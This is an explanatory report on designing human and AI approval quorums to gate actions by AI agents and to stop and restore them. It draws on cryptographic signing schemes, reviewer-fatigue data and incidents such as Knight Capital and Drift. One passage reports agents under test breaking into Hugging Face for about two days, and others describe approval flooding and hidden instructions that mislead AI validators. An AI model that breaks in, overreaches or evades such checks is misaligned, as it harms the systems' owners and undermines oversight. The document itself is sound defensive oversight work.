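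None of these sources gives reply times for each signer, which the firm would need to test the exponential model. Records of real emergencies often contain even less timing information. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) gives the minute at which Arbitrum's council froze 30,766 stolen ether in April, but not when the council learned of the theft. The blockchain shows when a transaction went through but seldom when each person signed, because Safe usually receives all the signatures together.

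The firm can collect data from its rehearsals. Twelve monthly rehearsals with five signers give 60 reply times, enough to estimate the average to within about 25%. The rehearsals should be unannounced and held at different hours, or the data will only show how fast people reply when they expect a request.

### How long an approval should count

An approval window is the period within which all m approvals must arrive to count together. Without one, an approval stays valid until someone uses it, even if the facts behind it have changed. Ana may approve a software change on Monday, but the change may no longer be safe when the third approval arrives on Thursday. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) makes the same point about robots controlled by an AI model. In its system, a signed mission authorises an action only in a given state and at a given time, so permission to deliver a medicine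 before 14:30 does not cover delivering it at 15:00.

A window also stops an attacker from collecting approvals one at a time. Without one, someone who tricks one signer a month into approving the same fraudulent payment would have three approvals after three months. With a one-hour window, the attacker must deceive three people within the same hour. A window doesn't help against stolen keys, because a thief can collect three and then sign with all of them at once.

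Suppose that all approvals must arrive within 15 minutes of the first, the default in one Internet-Draft, a proposal for an internet standard. In a 3-of-5 quorum, at least two of the other four signers must then reply within 15 minutes. Each has a 39% chance of doing so, so the chance that at least two do is

1 − 0.607⁴ − 4 × 0.393 × 0.607³ = 51%

About half of the requests would therefore fail even though every signer is willing to approve. If the 15 minutes started with the request instead of the first approval, only 31% would succeed.

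| Quorum | Completes within 15 minutes of the first approval | Within 30 minutes | Window needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 51% | 86% | 42 minutes |
| 4-of-5 | 17% | 53% | 70 minutes |
| 5-of-5 | 2% | 16% | 131 minutes |
| 4-of-7 | 44% | 86% | 39 minutes |

A firm that raises its threshold should therefore lengthen the window. If approvals don't carry over after a failed attempt, a 15-minute window increases the average wait from 23.5 to 34 minutes for a 3-of-5 quorum and from 38.5 minutes to almost two hours for a 4-of-5 quorum. Restarting also means people have to approve the same request repeatedly, and they may stop reading it.

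To choose a window, the firm should first ask how quickly the facts behind a request go out of date. If an invoice stays accurate for a day, a window of several hours is safe and almost every request will succeed. If the facts change within 15 minutes, a 3-of-5 quorum is too slow, and adding two signers while keeping the threshold at three would raise the success rate only to 76%. Setting a daily time when all the signers are at their desks would help more, as long as the request can wait until then.

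The firm can also allow a long window and have a program check the facts again just before the action takes effect. For a software change, the program could verify that the files are exactly the ones the signers approved and refuse the change if they are not. The program will detect only the differences it was written to look for.

The program that counts approvals can enforce the window, provided the people requesting approval can't change its clock. *A Time-Bound Signature Scheme for Blockchains* (2025) describes signatures that a blockchain stops accepting after a block number the signer chooses. The scheme is meant to stop the people who order transactions from profiting by delaying them. For a quorum, it would set a deadline for using an approval but would not require the approvals to arrive close together.

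### Delay between machines

After people approve, their devices still have to produce a valid authorisation. In a three-of-five multisignature, each device signs independently, and any three signatures are enough. In a threshold signature, the devices have to exchange messages, and a slow or faulty one can spoil the work of the others.

FROST, specified in RFC 9591 (Connolly et al.), needs two rounds of messages, which a coordinator passes between the signers. The coordinator may be a separate server. In round one, each signer's device generates one-time secret random numbers and sends the coordinator a commitment, a value that fixes those numbers without revealing them. In round two, the coordinator sends every signer the message to be signed and the full list of commitments. Each device uses its key share, its random numbers and that list to compute a signature share, and the coordinator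 adds the shares to get the signature.

Because every signature share depends on the list of participants, nobody can replace a signer who drops out after round one. The remaining signers must start again with new random numbers. As Connolly and colleagues explain, one participant can therefore abort a session by sending a faulty share or none. The coordinator can find a faulty share by checking each one, and the firm can leave that signer out next time. A signer who sends nothing is harder to deal with, because the coordinator can't tell refusal from a slow connection.

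Dropouts matter more for larger thresholds. If each participant has a 10% chance of dropping out during a session, a session with three signers fails 27% of the time and one with eleven fails 69% of the time.

The wait also depends on when the coordinator picks the signers. If it picks three of the firm's five signers before anyone has read the request, the session has to wait for those three, which takes 55 minutes on average. The firm should instead let all five review the request first and start the session with the first three who approve, which takes 23.5 minutes on average.

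ROAST, a procedure that runs on top of FROST, solves this problem for automated signers. Ruffing, Jin and Nick explain the procedure in *ROAST* with an imaginary council in which seven of thirteen members must sign a bill, on paper that bears the watermarks of exactly those seven. A secretary keeps a list of members who are free to sign. Whenever seven names are on the list, the secretary crosses them off and gives those members a new copy of the bill. A member goes back on the list only after signing correctly. Six disruptive members can therefore hold up at most six copies, and a seventh would go only to honest members, who would complete it. Preparing a copy for every possible group of seven would take 1,716 copies.

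ROAST needs at most n−m+1 sessions, which is three for a 3-of-5 quorum, and works without determining whether a silent signer is slow or hostile. It still needs m honest signers and a working coordinator. A faulty coordinator can't forge a signature, but it can stall the process until someone replaces it.

Measured machine delays are short. Schacher (2024), in *ROAST in Rust*, ran ROAST on servers in data centres around the world. With seven signers and a threshold of five, a signature took 0.36 seconds on average, or 0.76 seconds when two signers were disruptive. The disruptive signers could not coordinate, and a signature usually needed about two sessions. Schacher notes that the original ROAST experiments averaged 6.4 seconds in the worst case, with 67 of 100 signers required and the other 33 working together to disrupt the process.

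Some other threshold signatures take longer because their devices exchange more messages. *Crossroads* (2026), a design for using assets across several blockchains, includes timings for a threshold version of ECDSA, the signature method that Ethereum uses. With a simulated network delay of 0.1 seconds per round trip, three signers took 0.82 seconds and fifteen took 4.61 seconds. The results closely fit 3n−1 round trips for n participating signers, so each additional signer adds about three round trips. With a delay of one second per round trip, fifteen signers finished in 44 seconds, about a thirtieth of the 23.5 minutes that the firm's 3-of-5 quorum takes to reply.

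## Gating AI systems that act faster than people can approve

Even a quorum that replies quickly can fall behind, because AI agents can propose more actions than the signers have time to read.

### How many actions five people can review

In the firm's 3-of-5 quorum, each action needs three reviews of 5 minutes, or 15 minutes of the signers' time. Five signers who do nothing else have 300 minutes an hour between them, so they can release at most 20 actions an hour. With n signers, a threshold of m and r minutes per review, the limit is

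Actions per hour = (n × 60) ÷ (m × r)

If each action needs three approvals and each review takes five minutes, five full-time signers can approve 20 actions an hour. A hundred agents that each propose one action an hour need five times that capacity, so the firm would have to employ 25 full-time signers or cut each review to one minute. Raising the threshold to four would lower the original limit to 15 actions an hour.

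The formula assumes that nobody reviews an action that already has three approvals. If all five signers read every request, the quorum handles only 12 an hour, and hiring more signers doesn't help, because each one still spends 5 minutes on every request. The firm can avoid the wasted reviews by sending each request to only three signers, but the average wait then rises from 23.5 to 55 minutes.

Waits also lengthen well before the signers reach their limit. Suppose requests arrive at random and the signers, as a group, review them one at a time, taking three minutes each on average. The average wait before review begins is then 3 minutes when the signers are at 50% of capacity, 27 minutes at 90% and 57 minutes at 95%.

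Signers also have other jobs. If each spends one hour a day on reviews, the quorum can release 20 actions a day, while a hundred agents working around the clock propose 2,400. The signers can review less than 1% of these, so the firm has to decide which ones they review.

### How fast harm grows and what waiting costs

For each kind of action, the firm should ask how fast harm grows if the action is wrong and what is lost by waiting if it is right.

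A case from before AI agents shows how fast harm can grow. In 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, added a feature to the program that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still held disused code. On 1 August, the first orders for the new feature activated that server's old code, which kept trading after an order was complete. In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

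If the loss grew steadily, at about $10 million a minute, a quorum that took 23.5 minutes to reply would have stopped it after about $240 million. An automatic limit could have acted much sooner. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit and, at their average pace, passed it in about a second. But Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders, so staff had to spot the problem on a screen that didn't show the limits. While looking for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old code there too.

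People had time to prevent the loss before trading began. Knight had several days to check the installation a second time, and the SEC concluded that this simple step could have caught the missed server. On the morning of the loss, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. A quorum would have suited the installation, where a delay would have done little harm, but would have been far too slow for the trading. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

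AI agents can also act for a long time before anyone stops them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, dates the first break-in to early on 11 July. Many of the agents stopped after most of a day, at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, about two days after the first break-in. When an agent acts without asking for approval, the time people take to notice can matter far more than the time a quorum takes to reply.

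The two questions can be combined into a rough test. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, q the chance that the signers would catch it, and H the harm it would do before someone could stop or undo it. Let R be the cost of the reviews and W the cost of waiting when the action is right. Holding the action for approval is worthwhile if

p × q × H > R + (1 − p) × W

Suppose one payment in a thousand is wrong, the signers catch half of those, and each review takes 15 minutes of their time, which costs $15. If waiting costs nothing, holding a payment is worthwhile only when it exceeds $30,000. On the same assumptions, reviewing a permissions change that could cost $1 million saves $500 on average, so the quorum should review every such change. Delaying a repair to a security hole may cost $10 a minute, or $235 over an average wait of 23.5 minutes. If engineers can quickly undo a bad repair,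 the agent should make it at once and let people review it afterwards.

| Action an agent prepares | Harm if it is wrong | Cost of waiting if it is right | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to permissions | Can spread quickly | Low | Hold for 4-of-5 |
| Large payment to a new supplier | Immediate and often final | Low for a few hours | Hold for 3-of-5 |
| Small payments to known suppliers | Small each time | Low each time, but many reviews | Approve a total in advance |
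| Software update | Grows with the number of machines | Moderate | Release in stages |
| Reversible security repair | Ends when someone undoes it | High every minute | Act first, review afterwards |

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a simpler scheme in which a program refuses some actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, based on how much damage each could do and whether it could be undone. The scheme ignores the harm that waiting can cause, so it would treat an urgent repair the same as a routine change that could do equal damage. It also makes the sorting program a target, because no signer sees a dangerous action that the program has classed as safe.

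### Alternatives to reviewing every action

Holding actions by default protects best against wrong actions, because an action doesn't go ahead if nobody answers. But it takes up the signers' time and delays right actions too, so the firm should reserve it for the 20 or so actions a day that its signers have time to read.

An envelope is an approval given in advance for a limited set of actions. For example, three signers might let the agents pay twelve named suppliers up to $2,000 at a time and $27,000 in total, until Friday. The agents can then pay an invoice within seconds at any hour. If something goes wrong, though, they can also spend the whole $27,000 within seconds without further approval.

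A larger envelope saves reviews but puts more money at risk. Let S be the firm's yearly spending through envelopes, c the cost of approving one, and k the number of times a year that someone misuses one. If each misuse loses the whole amount A, the yearly cost is

c × S/A + k × A

As the envelope A grows, review costs fall and expected losses from misuse rise. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives A = √(cS/k), where c is the cost per approval, S is yearly spending and k is the expected number of misuses per year. With $5 million of spending, $15 per approval and one misuse every ten years, the best envelope is about $27,000. The firm would approve 183 envelopes a year, at a cost of about $2,700 in reviews and $2,700 in expected losses. If the average payment is $500, reviewing all 10,000 payments separately would cost $150,000. Because the best envelope grows with the square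 root of spending, a firm that spends four times as much should only double the size of its envelopes.

The formula assumes that only one envelope is open at a time and that larger ones don't attract more thieves. If five are open, the firm can lose five times as much. The payment program should count the total across all agents and open envelopes, or an agent could avoid a limit by splitting one payment into many. The expiry date limits how long a thief can use whatever remains unspent. An envelope also doesn't prevent unjustified payments, since an agent could stay within every limit while paying a real supplier for goods that nobody ordered.

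Releasing an action in stages works for changes that the firm can undo. An agent could install an update on one machine, wait an hour, and install it on the others only if the first still works. The quorum can then examine the results from the first machine as well as the agent's prediction. The release takes longer, though, and the firm has to run two versions at once. Staged release rarely works for payments and emails, because nobody can reliably take them back.

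Each stage of a rollout needs to include real work on a small scale, with a limit on the effects. Knight installed its new code over successive days, but no orders used the new feature until 1 August, so the early stages couldn't reveal the fault. Limiting the number of machines didn't limit the damage either, because a single faulty server produced almost 19,000 trades per order on average.

Limiting the agents' rate reduces the damage they can do before someone intervenes. The maximum loss is the number of actions per hour, times the loss per action, times the hours until someone stops them. At 10 payments an hour of up to $2,000 each, a fault that the signers stop after 23.5 minutes costs at most about $8,000, while one that runs for an eight-hour night costs up to $160,000. The limit must apply to all the agents together, since a hundred agents limited to one payment an hour each can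 still make a hundred payments an hour. A rate limit slows correct actions as much as wrong ones, so the firm has to decide which go first in the queue.

These methods work well together. An envelope can have a rate limit, and the quorum can hold any payment that falls outside the envelope. Only the quorum should be able to change the limits, and the agents must not be able to change the program that enforces them.

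### How carefully people approve agents' requests

The earlier calculation assumed that signers catch half of wrong payments. The best recent evidence on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

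A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People seem to examine a plan more closely than another request in a long series. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

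Anthropic also tested users' attention directly. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check by an AI model blocked 89% of the same commands.

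Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results to explain why the automatic check had become the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. The firm's signers have more to lose and should do better, but they too would probably do worse as a session goes on if they read requests all day. If the quorum caught only 13.6% of wrong payments instead of half, it would be worth holding only payments above about $110,000.

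An attacker can cause this fatigue by flooding people with requests. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found no limit on such floods within a run in any of the seven agent systems where this could be measured, though it tested the effect on simulated approvers, not people. The firm should cap the number of requests waiting at any time and stop agents from resubmitting requests that signers have just refused.

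The firm can repeat Anthropic's test on its own signers by sending each of them a plainly wrong request once a month that the system will never carry out. After a year it would have 60 results, enough to estimate a refusal rate of 50% to within about 13 percentage points. The firm should tell signers that such tests happen but not when, which also gives them a reason to keep reading the requests.

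### Whether another approver adds scrutiny

Suppose each of the firm's five signers would refuse a dangerous request 13.6% of the time, independently of the others. In an ordinary 3-of-5 quorum, any three approvals are enough, so at least three signers must refuse to stop the request, which happens 2% of the time. A quorum of careless signers is therefore a weaker check than one careless signer acting alone, who would stop 13.6% of dangerous requests.

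The table shows the share of dangerous actions that the quorum stops, first under that rule and then under one where any refusal stops the action. The second column assumes that exactly the threshold number of signers read the request.

| Quorum | A refusal withholds one approval | Any refusal stops the action |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 2% | 36% |
| 4-of-5 | 14% | 44% |
| 5-of-5 | 52% | 52% |

Raising the threshold from three approvals to four helps under both rules if the signers stay equally careful. They may become less careful, because a fourth approval adds a third to the reviewing work and each signer may expect the others to find any problem. Under the first rule, the gain disappears if each signer's refusal rate falls from 13.6% to just under 5%, which is about as low as the testers' rate fell after 50 requests. Under the second rule, it disappears if the rate falls to 10.4%.

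For a firm with a 3-of-5 quorum, changing what a refusal does would help more than requiring a fourth approval. If a single refusal vetoed an action, though, one corrupt signer could block everything. A compromise is to let a refusal with a written reason raise the threshold from three to four. The other four signers would then all have to read the objection and approve, so it would take two people to block an action.

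Many hospitals also use a form of two-person approval, requiring two nurses to check certain medicines. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. One reason may be that the second check is seldom independent. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues, 2021) reports on direct observation of nurses giving medicines to children in hospital. Where the rules required a double check, the two nurses worked independently only about 1% of the time, and the second nurse usually already knew the first one's answer.

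These studies suggest that a firm can't assume a second approval adds a second review. They included few independent checks, so they don't show that such checks are useless. Each signer should see the request itself and learn how the others voted only after voting.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a similar condition for systems that identify people at a distance from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately" verified and confirmed it, though the law can't ensure that either of them looks closely. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027.

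### EP-QUORUM, a proposed format for approvals

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), the Internet-Draft with the default 15-minute window, proposes a common format for such approvals and is written with AI agents in mind. Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, published it as an individual submission, which anyone can make. It is not a standard, and the current version expires in March 2027.

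Under EP-QUORUM, the organisation writes its rule as a short policy. The table shows the main fields and how the firm might fill them in for permission changes.

| Field | Meaning | The firm's setting |
|---|---|---|
| mode | Whether any listed people may approve or they must follow a fixed order | threshold (any order) |
| required | Number of approvals, m | 4 |
| approvers | Who may approve, and in which role | The five signers |
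| distinct_humans | Whether each approval must come from a different person | true, the default |
| window_sec | Longest time between the first approval and any later one | 4,200, instead of the default 900 |

The longer window comes from the earlier calculation that a 4-of-5 quorum needs 70 minutes to succeed 95% of the time.

Each signer approves on their own device, which signs a fingerprint of the exact action. A program then checks that every signature is valid, that every approval is for this action, and that every signer is on the list in the right role. It also checks that no person or key appears twice, that no signer requested the action, and that there are enough approvals within the time window. If any check fails, or the program meets something it doesn't recognise, it rejects the action, so one invalid signature blocks approval even if the other four are valid.

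This strictness lowers the risk of a wrong action but raises the risk of a blocked one. To limit blocking, the server that collects approvals checks each one on arrival and leaves out any that fail. The program that carries out the action then repeats all the checks, in case the server can't be trusted. It must also get the policy from its own trusted source. Otherwise an attacker could send one approval with a policy that requires only one.

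The window is weaker than it looks. The check compares the times written in the approvals, and Schrock warns that this doesn't prevent backdating.

An optional feature is meant to prove that approvals came in order. Each signer after the first signs a fingerprint of the previous person's completed approval, including its signature, so nobody could have produced the later approval first. Earlier versions of the draft left out the signature, so people could prepare all the forms in advance and sign them in reverse order. Schrock corrected this in September 2026 but claims no formal proof of the new method. Even if it works as intended, it shows only that the earlier approval existed, and the later signer may never have read it.

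Schrock acknowledges that a quorum doesn't stop m approvers who collude, an attacker who coerces all of them, or one person who has registered under several names. The signatures show afterwards who approved, which may deter some people, but Schrock forbids implementers of the format to call a quorum collusion-proof. Schrock also warns that extra approvers can worsen approval fatigue if nobody feels responsible for the decision. The draft therefore restricts quorums to rare actions with serious consequences, and advises organisations to track how long people in each role take to sign and how often they refuse.

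An organisation may also discount an approval given too soon after the signer opens the request. If a review should take five minutes, for example, it could question any approval given in under one. This would catch the most careless signers, but someone could still leave the request open and approve it later without reading it. The timing records also come from the system that collects the approvals, so whoever controls that system could alter them.

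Schrock advises showing each later signer what the earlier ones decided, at least for high-value actions that follow a fixed order, which fits poorly with the hospital evidence. This is meant to stop a dishonest system from describing the same action differently to each signer, but it also tells the second signer how the first one decided. The firm can get most of the protection by showing every signer the same text, generated from the action itself, and hiding the votes until all are in.

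### Letting other AI systems vote

AI models can review actions about as fast as agents propose them. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) designed a system in which a group of models, called validators, votes on changes an agent wants to make to cloud systems. In one example, an agent trying to fix a database connection opens the database to the whole internet. The agent has permission to change that setting and the command is valid, so ordinary checks let it through.

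The agent submits the proposed change with a record of what it observed and which tools it used. A control program first scores how serious the consequences could be. It takes the highest of several measures, including how hard the change would be to undo and how sensitive the data is, and raises the score if the evidence is weak. A change that scores 0.4 for reach, 0.1 for irreversibility and 0.9 for data sensitivity therefore gets at least 0.9, whereas an average would give it only 0.47.

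The control program then picks validators that use different models and play different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each works in isolation, cannot change anything, and votes to approve or reject. An approval counts in proportion to the validator's authority and to a confidence score based on its past reliability. If three validators of equal authority approve with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the total of 2.3 might be enough for a minor change that needs 2.0 but not for a serious one that needs 2.5. A confident rejection from a validator in a critical role blocks the change whatever the total. A separate program makes the change only after checking the signed votes and confirming that the control program picked the right validators.

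He and Yu tested the design on 500 invented scenarios. A single AI validator approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes and the group approved 0.3%, with a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds depending on the risk. The firm's 3-of-5 quorum takes over 300 times as long. However, the safety figures exclude the ambiguous scenarios, where an organisation would most want a second opinion.

The main technical objection is that the models may make the same mistakes, since they learn from similar data. To reduce this risk, He and Yu estimate how often each pair of validators fails together, keep closely matched pairs out of the same group, and assume the worst about models from the same family unless they have evidence otherwise. They do not claim a mathematical guarantee that an approved change is safe.

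In the beta-factor model, if every validator approves 18.5% of unsafe changes and a fraction β of those errors is common to all of them, the group approves at least β × 18.5%. To reach the reported 0.3%, β must be no more than about 1.6%. If β were 10%, the group would approve at least 1.85%, about six times the reported rate. Specialised validators may be more accurate than the single one in the test, which would allow a higher β. But an attacker can deliberately cause shared errors by hiding instructions in the evidence that every validator reads.

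In Anthropic's experiment, human testers caught few of the dangerous commands that an AI check missed. The check missed 116 of 1,053, and the testers refused only 6 of those (about 5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it caught (about 15%). Commands that were hard for the model also seem to have been hard for people. Adding a tester to the AI check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. More attentive signers might add more, but the firm shouldn't multiply the two miss rates as if they were independent.

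The other objection is that if validators approve an action, no person has decided that it should happen and no signer is answerable for it. He and Yu argue that human review is too slow for a busy system and that tired reviewers approve carelessly, which the tests of Claude Code support. But their design moves human authority to the settings, because whoever chooses the validators, their weights and the thresholds decides what will pass. The firm should treat a change to any of these like a change to permissions and require four of its five signers to approve it.

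Under a more cautious arrangement, AI validators can refuse an action or pass it to people, but their votes never count towards m. The firm would still need the usual number of human approvals for permission changes and large payments. An AI check adds protection for the thousands of small actions that no signer would have read anyway. Anthropic uses its own check in a similar way. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method, and a person has to step in after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and Anthropic advises against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

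The firm also has to allow for false alarms. Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, the firm's hundred agents would cause about 10 false alarms a day. If each went straight to the quorum, they would take up half of the 20 reviews the signers can do each day.

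## Setting different quorums for stopping, approving and restoring

The firm's AI agents can spend from pre-approved budgets and make reversible repairs without further approval. If an agent starts doing harm within those limits, the signers can't stop it by refusing new requests. They need a separate power to stop the agents and a rule for starting them again.

One threshold rarely suits stopping, approving and restoring, because mistakes in each do different amounts of harm. An unnecessary stop leaves the agents idle for a while, but a late one can mean losing everything they can reach, so stopping should require few approvers. Restoring gives the agents back all their permissions at once, so it should require at least as much care as approving a payment.

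### One signer to stop

If any one of the five signers can stop the agents, stopping them takes 6 minutes on average, compared with 23.5 minutes if three must agree. When a fault costs $10,000 a minute, the one-signer rule saves $175,000 on average.

Letting any one signer trigger a stop leads to more false stops. Suppose each signer has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless alert for an emergency. The chance that at least one does so is 23% with five signers, 30% with seven and 40% with ten. Going from five signers to seven also shortens the wait for a stop, but only from 6 minutes to 4.3.

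Requiring two signers cuts the chance of a false stop to 2.3% and lengthens the wait to 13.5 minutes. Suppose the firm has twelve harmless alerts and one real emergency a year, and a false stop costs $2,000 in idle time. The second signer then prevents about 2.4 false stops a year, saving about $4,900, but delays the stop in the real emergency by 7.5 minutes. One signer is the better choice if an emergency costs more than about $650 a minute, as Knight Capital's trading fault did at about $10 million a minute.

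These waits apply only when the signers are awake. When they aren't, the firm should also let an automatic limit stop the agents and leave only the restart to people.

A dishonest signer can't take money by ordering a stop, but can keep the agents idle indefinitely by ordering a new one each time the others lift the last. With the firm's figures, an attacker gains at least one of the five keys in 9.6% of years. The firm can limit the damage by letting each signer order one stop alone, then requiring a second signer for any further stop by that person until three signers renew the signer's right to order one alone.

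### At least the normal quorum to restore

If any one signer could lift a stop, a thief with one stolen key could undo every stop as fast as honest signers ordered them. If lifting a stop takes three signers, a thief needs three keys to do it, and three keys are also enough to approve payments.

A 4-of-5 quorum for restarting would protect against three stolen keys but would take longer, even when everyone agrees that the alarm was false. The firm can instead treat a stop like a written objection, which earlier raised the threshold for a payment from three to four. If the signer who ordered the stop agrees to lift it, two more approvals are enough. Otherwise all four of the others must approve. If an honest signer orders the stop, a thief with three keys can't restart the agents without another signer's approval, and two people are needed to keep them stopped.

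Given the firm's reply times, restoring takes about 36 minutes on average when the person who ordered the stop agrees and 62.5 minutes when the other four must act. Signers also need to be able to add their own stops when one is already in force, and each stop must be lifted separately. Otherwise a thief with three keys could order a stop first and then lift it. A stop must not suspend the signers' powers to restore the agents and replace keys, or one dishonest signer could also block the remedy.

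### Two approvals, a day's wait and a veto

A timelock can make a small quorum safe if other people can cancel an approved action during the wait. Suppose two of five signers can approve a payment, and any one signer can veto it during the 24-hour wait that follows. Assume each honest signer has a 10% chance of missing the notice.

A thief with exactly two keys, which happens in 0.376% of years, succeeds only if the other three signers all miss it. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. With three stolen keys, two people must miss it, and with four, one. In general, if w is the chance that an honest signer misses the notice and y the chance that a key is compromised,

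Takeover = sum of C(5, k) × yᵏ × (1−y)⁵⁻ᵏ × w⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 2 to 5

With y = 2% and w = 10%, this gives 0.0005% a year, about a seventeenth of the 0.008% for an immediate 3-of-5 quorum. The risk of lockout also falls, from 0.12% to 0.003%, because only two keys need to work.

The result depends almost entirely on w. If signers see the notice at a steady rate and 10% have missed it after 24 hours, then 32% have missed it after 12 hours and 1% after 48 hours.

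| Wait | Chance a signer misses the notice | Yearly takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 32% | 0.013% |
| 24 hours | 10% | 0.0005% |
| 48 hours | 1% | 0.000002% |
| Any length, nobody watching | 100% | 0.38% |

Halving the wait makes the delayed quorum riskier than the immediate 3-of-5. The two are equally risky when each signer misses about 27% of notices. A thief can also choose when to act, such as the evening before a public holiday. If half the signers would miss a notice sent then, the risk is 0.049%, six times that of the immediate quorum, so the firm should count the wait in working days.

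Signers may also all miss the same notice. If there is a 1% chance that the notice reaches nobody, because the email system is down or the thief has altered it, the takeover risk rises ninefold to 0.0043%. At about 2%, the delay no longer has an advantage over three immediate approvals. The firm should send notices by two unrelated routes, such as email and a phone message, and include them in its monthly rehearsals.

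A thief with two stolen keys can try again after each veto. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, one attempt a day gives a 31% chance of at least one success over a year. After a veto, someone should therefore call both signers who approved the request and replace the key of any signer who denies approving it.

The veto also has a drawback, because an attacker with a single key could cancel every request. The firm can prevent this by letting the other four signers overrule a veto if they all agree. With that rule, the takeover risk stays at about 0.0005%, and it takes two people to block a payment permanently.

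### Drift, where two approvals took effect at once

When a thief attacked Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, on 1 April 2026, any two of the five members of its security council could make administrative changes with immediate effect, according to the security company BlockSec. Blockaid, which sells transaction-checking tools, says Drift had moved to a new council with a 2-of-5 threshold and no timelock on about 27 March. Blockaid attributes the move to a change of members, so the move isn't evidence that Drift had just lowered its threshold.

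The thief persuaded two members to sign transactions that looked harmless. A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds, but the thief used durable nonces, which keep a transaction valid until someone submits it. According to Four Pillars, a research firm, the preparations began on 23 March, and the thief regained access to signers after the council changed. On 1 April the thief used the administrative powers to list a worthless token as collateral, switch off the withdrawal safeguards and take real assets in exchange. Drift put the loss at $280 million and described "a rapid takeover" of the council's powers (Garcia (2026)).

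By the firm's figures, an attacker is about 830 times as likely to succeed against a 2-of-5 quorum whose decisions take effect immediately as against one with a 24-hour wait and a veto. A wait might not have saved Drift, because the other three members would have had to recognise the change as hostile, and two of their colleagues had not. But it would have given them a day to examine an unexpected transfer of control. An approval window would also have helped, by cancelling signatures that the thief had stored.

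### How missile crews vote to launch, stop and override

The US Air Force had to set similar thresholds for the Minuteman, a nuclear missile that crews launch from underground. Its *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), written about a year before the first missiles were due to be ready, describes squadrons of 50 missiles, each run by five control centres. Two centres had to send the launch order, which makes a 2-of-5 quorum. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force account of the current Minuteman III, describes the same rule of two votes from separate crews. Each crew has two members who must turn their keys together, so a launch takes at least four people.

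A 2-of-5 quorum withstands one rogue centre and the loss of three, which suits a force that expects an enemy to destroy some of its centres. If only one was left, it could still launch the squadron after a six-hour delay. During the delay, any other working centre could suspend the order by sending an inhibit command.

The inhibit was deliberately weak because the committee didn't want any single officer to be able to block a launch permanently. A second launch order from a different centre started the countdown in spite of it. Wiese likewise reports that several centres can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. The firm should do the opposite, letting one person stop the agents but requiring several to restore them. The Air Force can't accept a blocked launch in a war, but idle agents do the firm little harm.

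The committee found that after one launch order and one inhibit, the missiles stayed primed, and a single further order from another centre would fire them. A cancelled launch therefore lowered the threshold from two to one, when the committee expected the crews to be "quite trigger happy." It recommended an automatic reset after a short delay. The firm has the same problem if approvals remain valid after a stop. A payment that already had two approvals would need only one more after the restart, even if the firm had ordered the stop because someone stole a key. Ordering a stop should cancel every pending approval.

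The committee recommended a separate switch that would keep each missile from being launched until a centre enabled it. The designers had the switch enable the missile if its cable was cut, since otherwise one explosion could disable ten missiles. The firm should do the opposite and have its agents stop if they lose contact with the approval system, though an attacker could then stop them by cutting the connection.

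Today, losing contact with a missile crew opens another route to launch, but people still have to give the order. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* quotes an account in which crews must send the missiles a stand-down order every six hours. If they fail to respond within ten minutes, the missiles start listening for a command from an aircraft. Like the falling thresholds in the section on lockout, this timer lowers a barrier when the usual signers don't respond.

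The committee also doubted the probabilities behind the system. Engineers had set the target probability of an accidental launch so low that the committee thought they were much more likely to have overlooked the worst kind of failure. It added that calculations usually assume independent events, which is wrong for people in similar surroundings. The firm's 0.0005% has the same weakness, and the 1% chance of a notice reaching nobody matters more than any of the figures used to calculate that 0.0005%.

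### A council that moved stolen money

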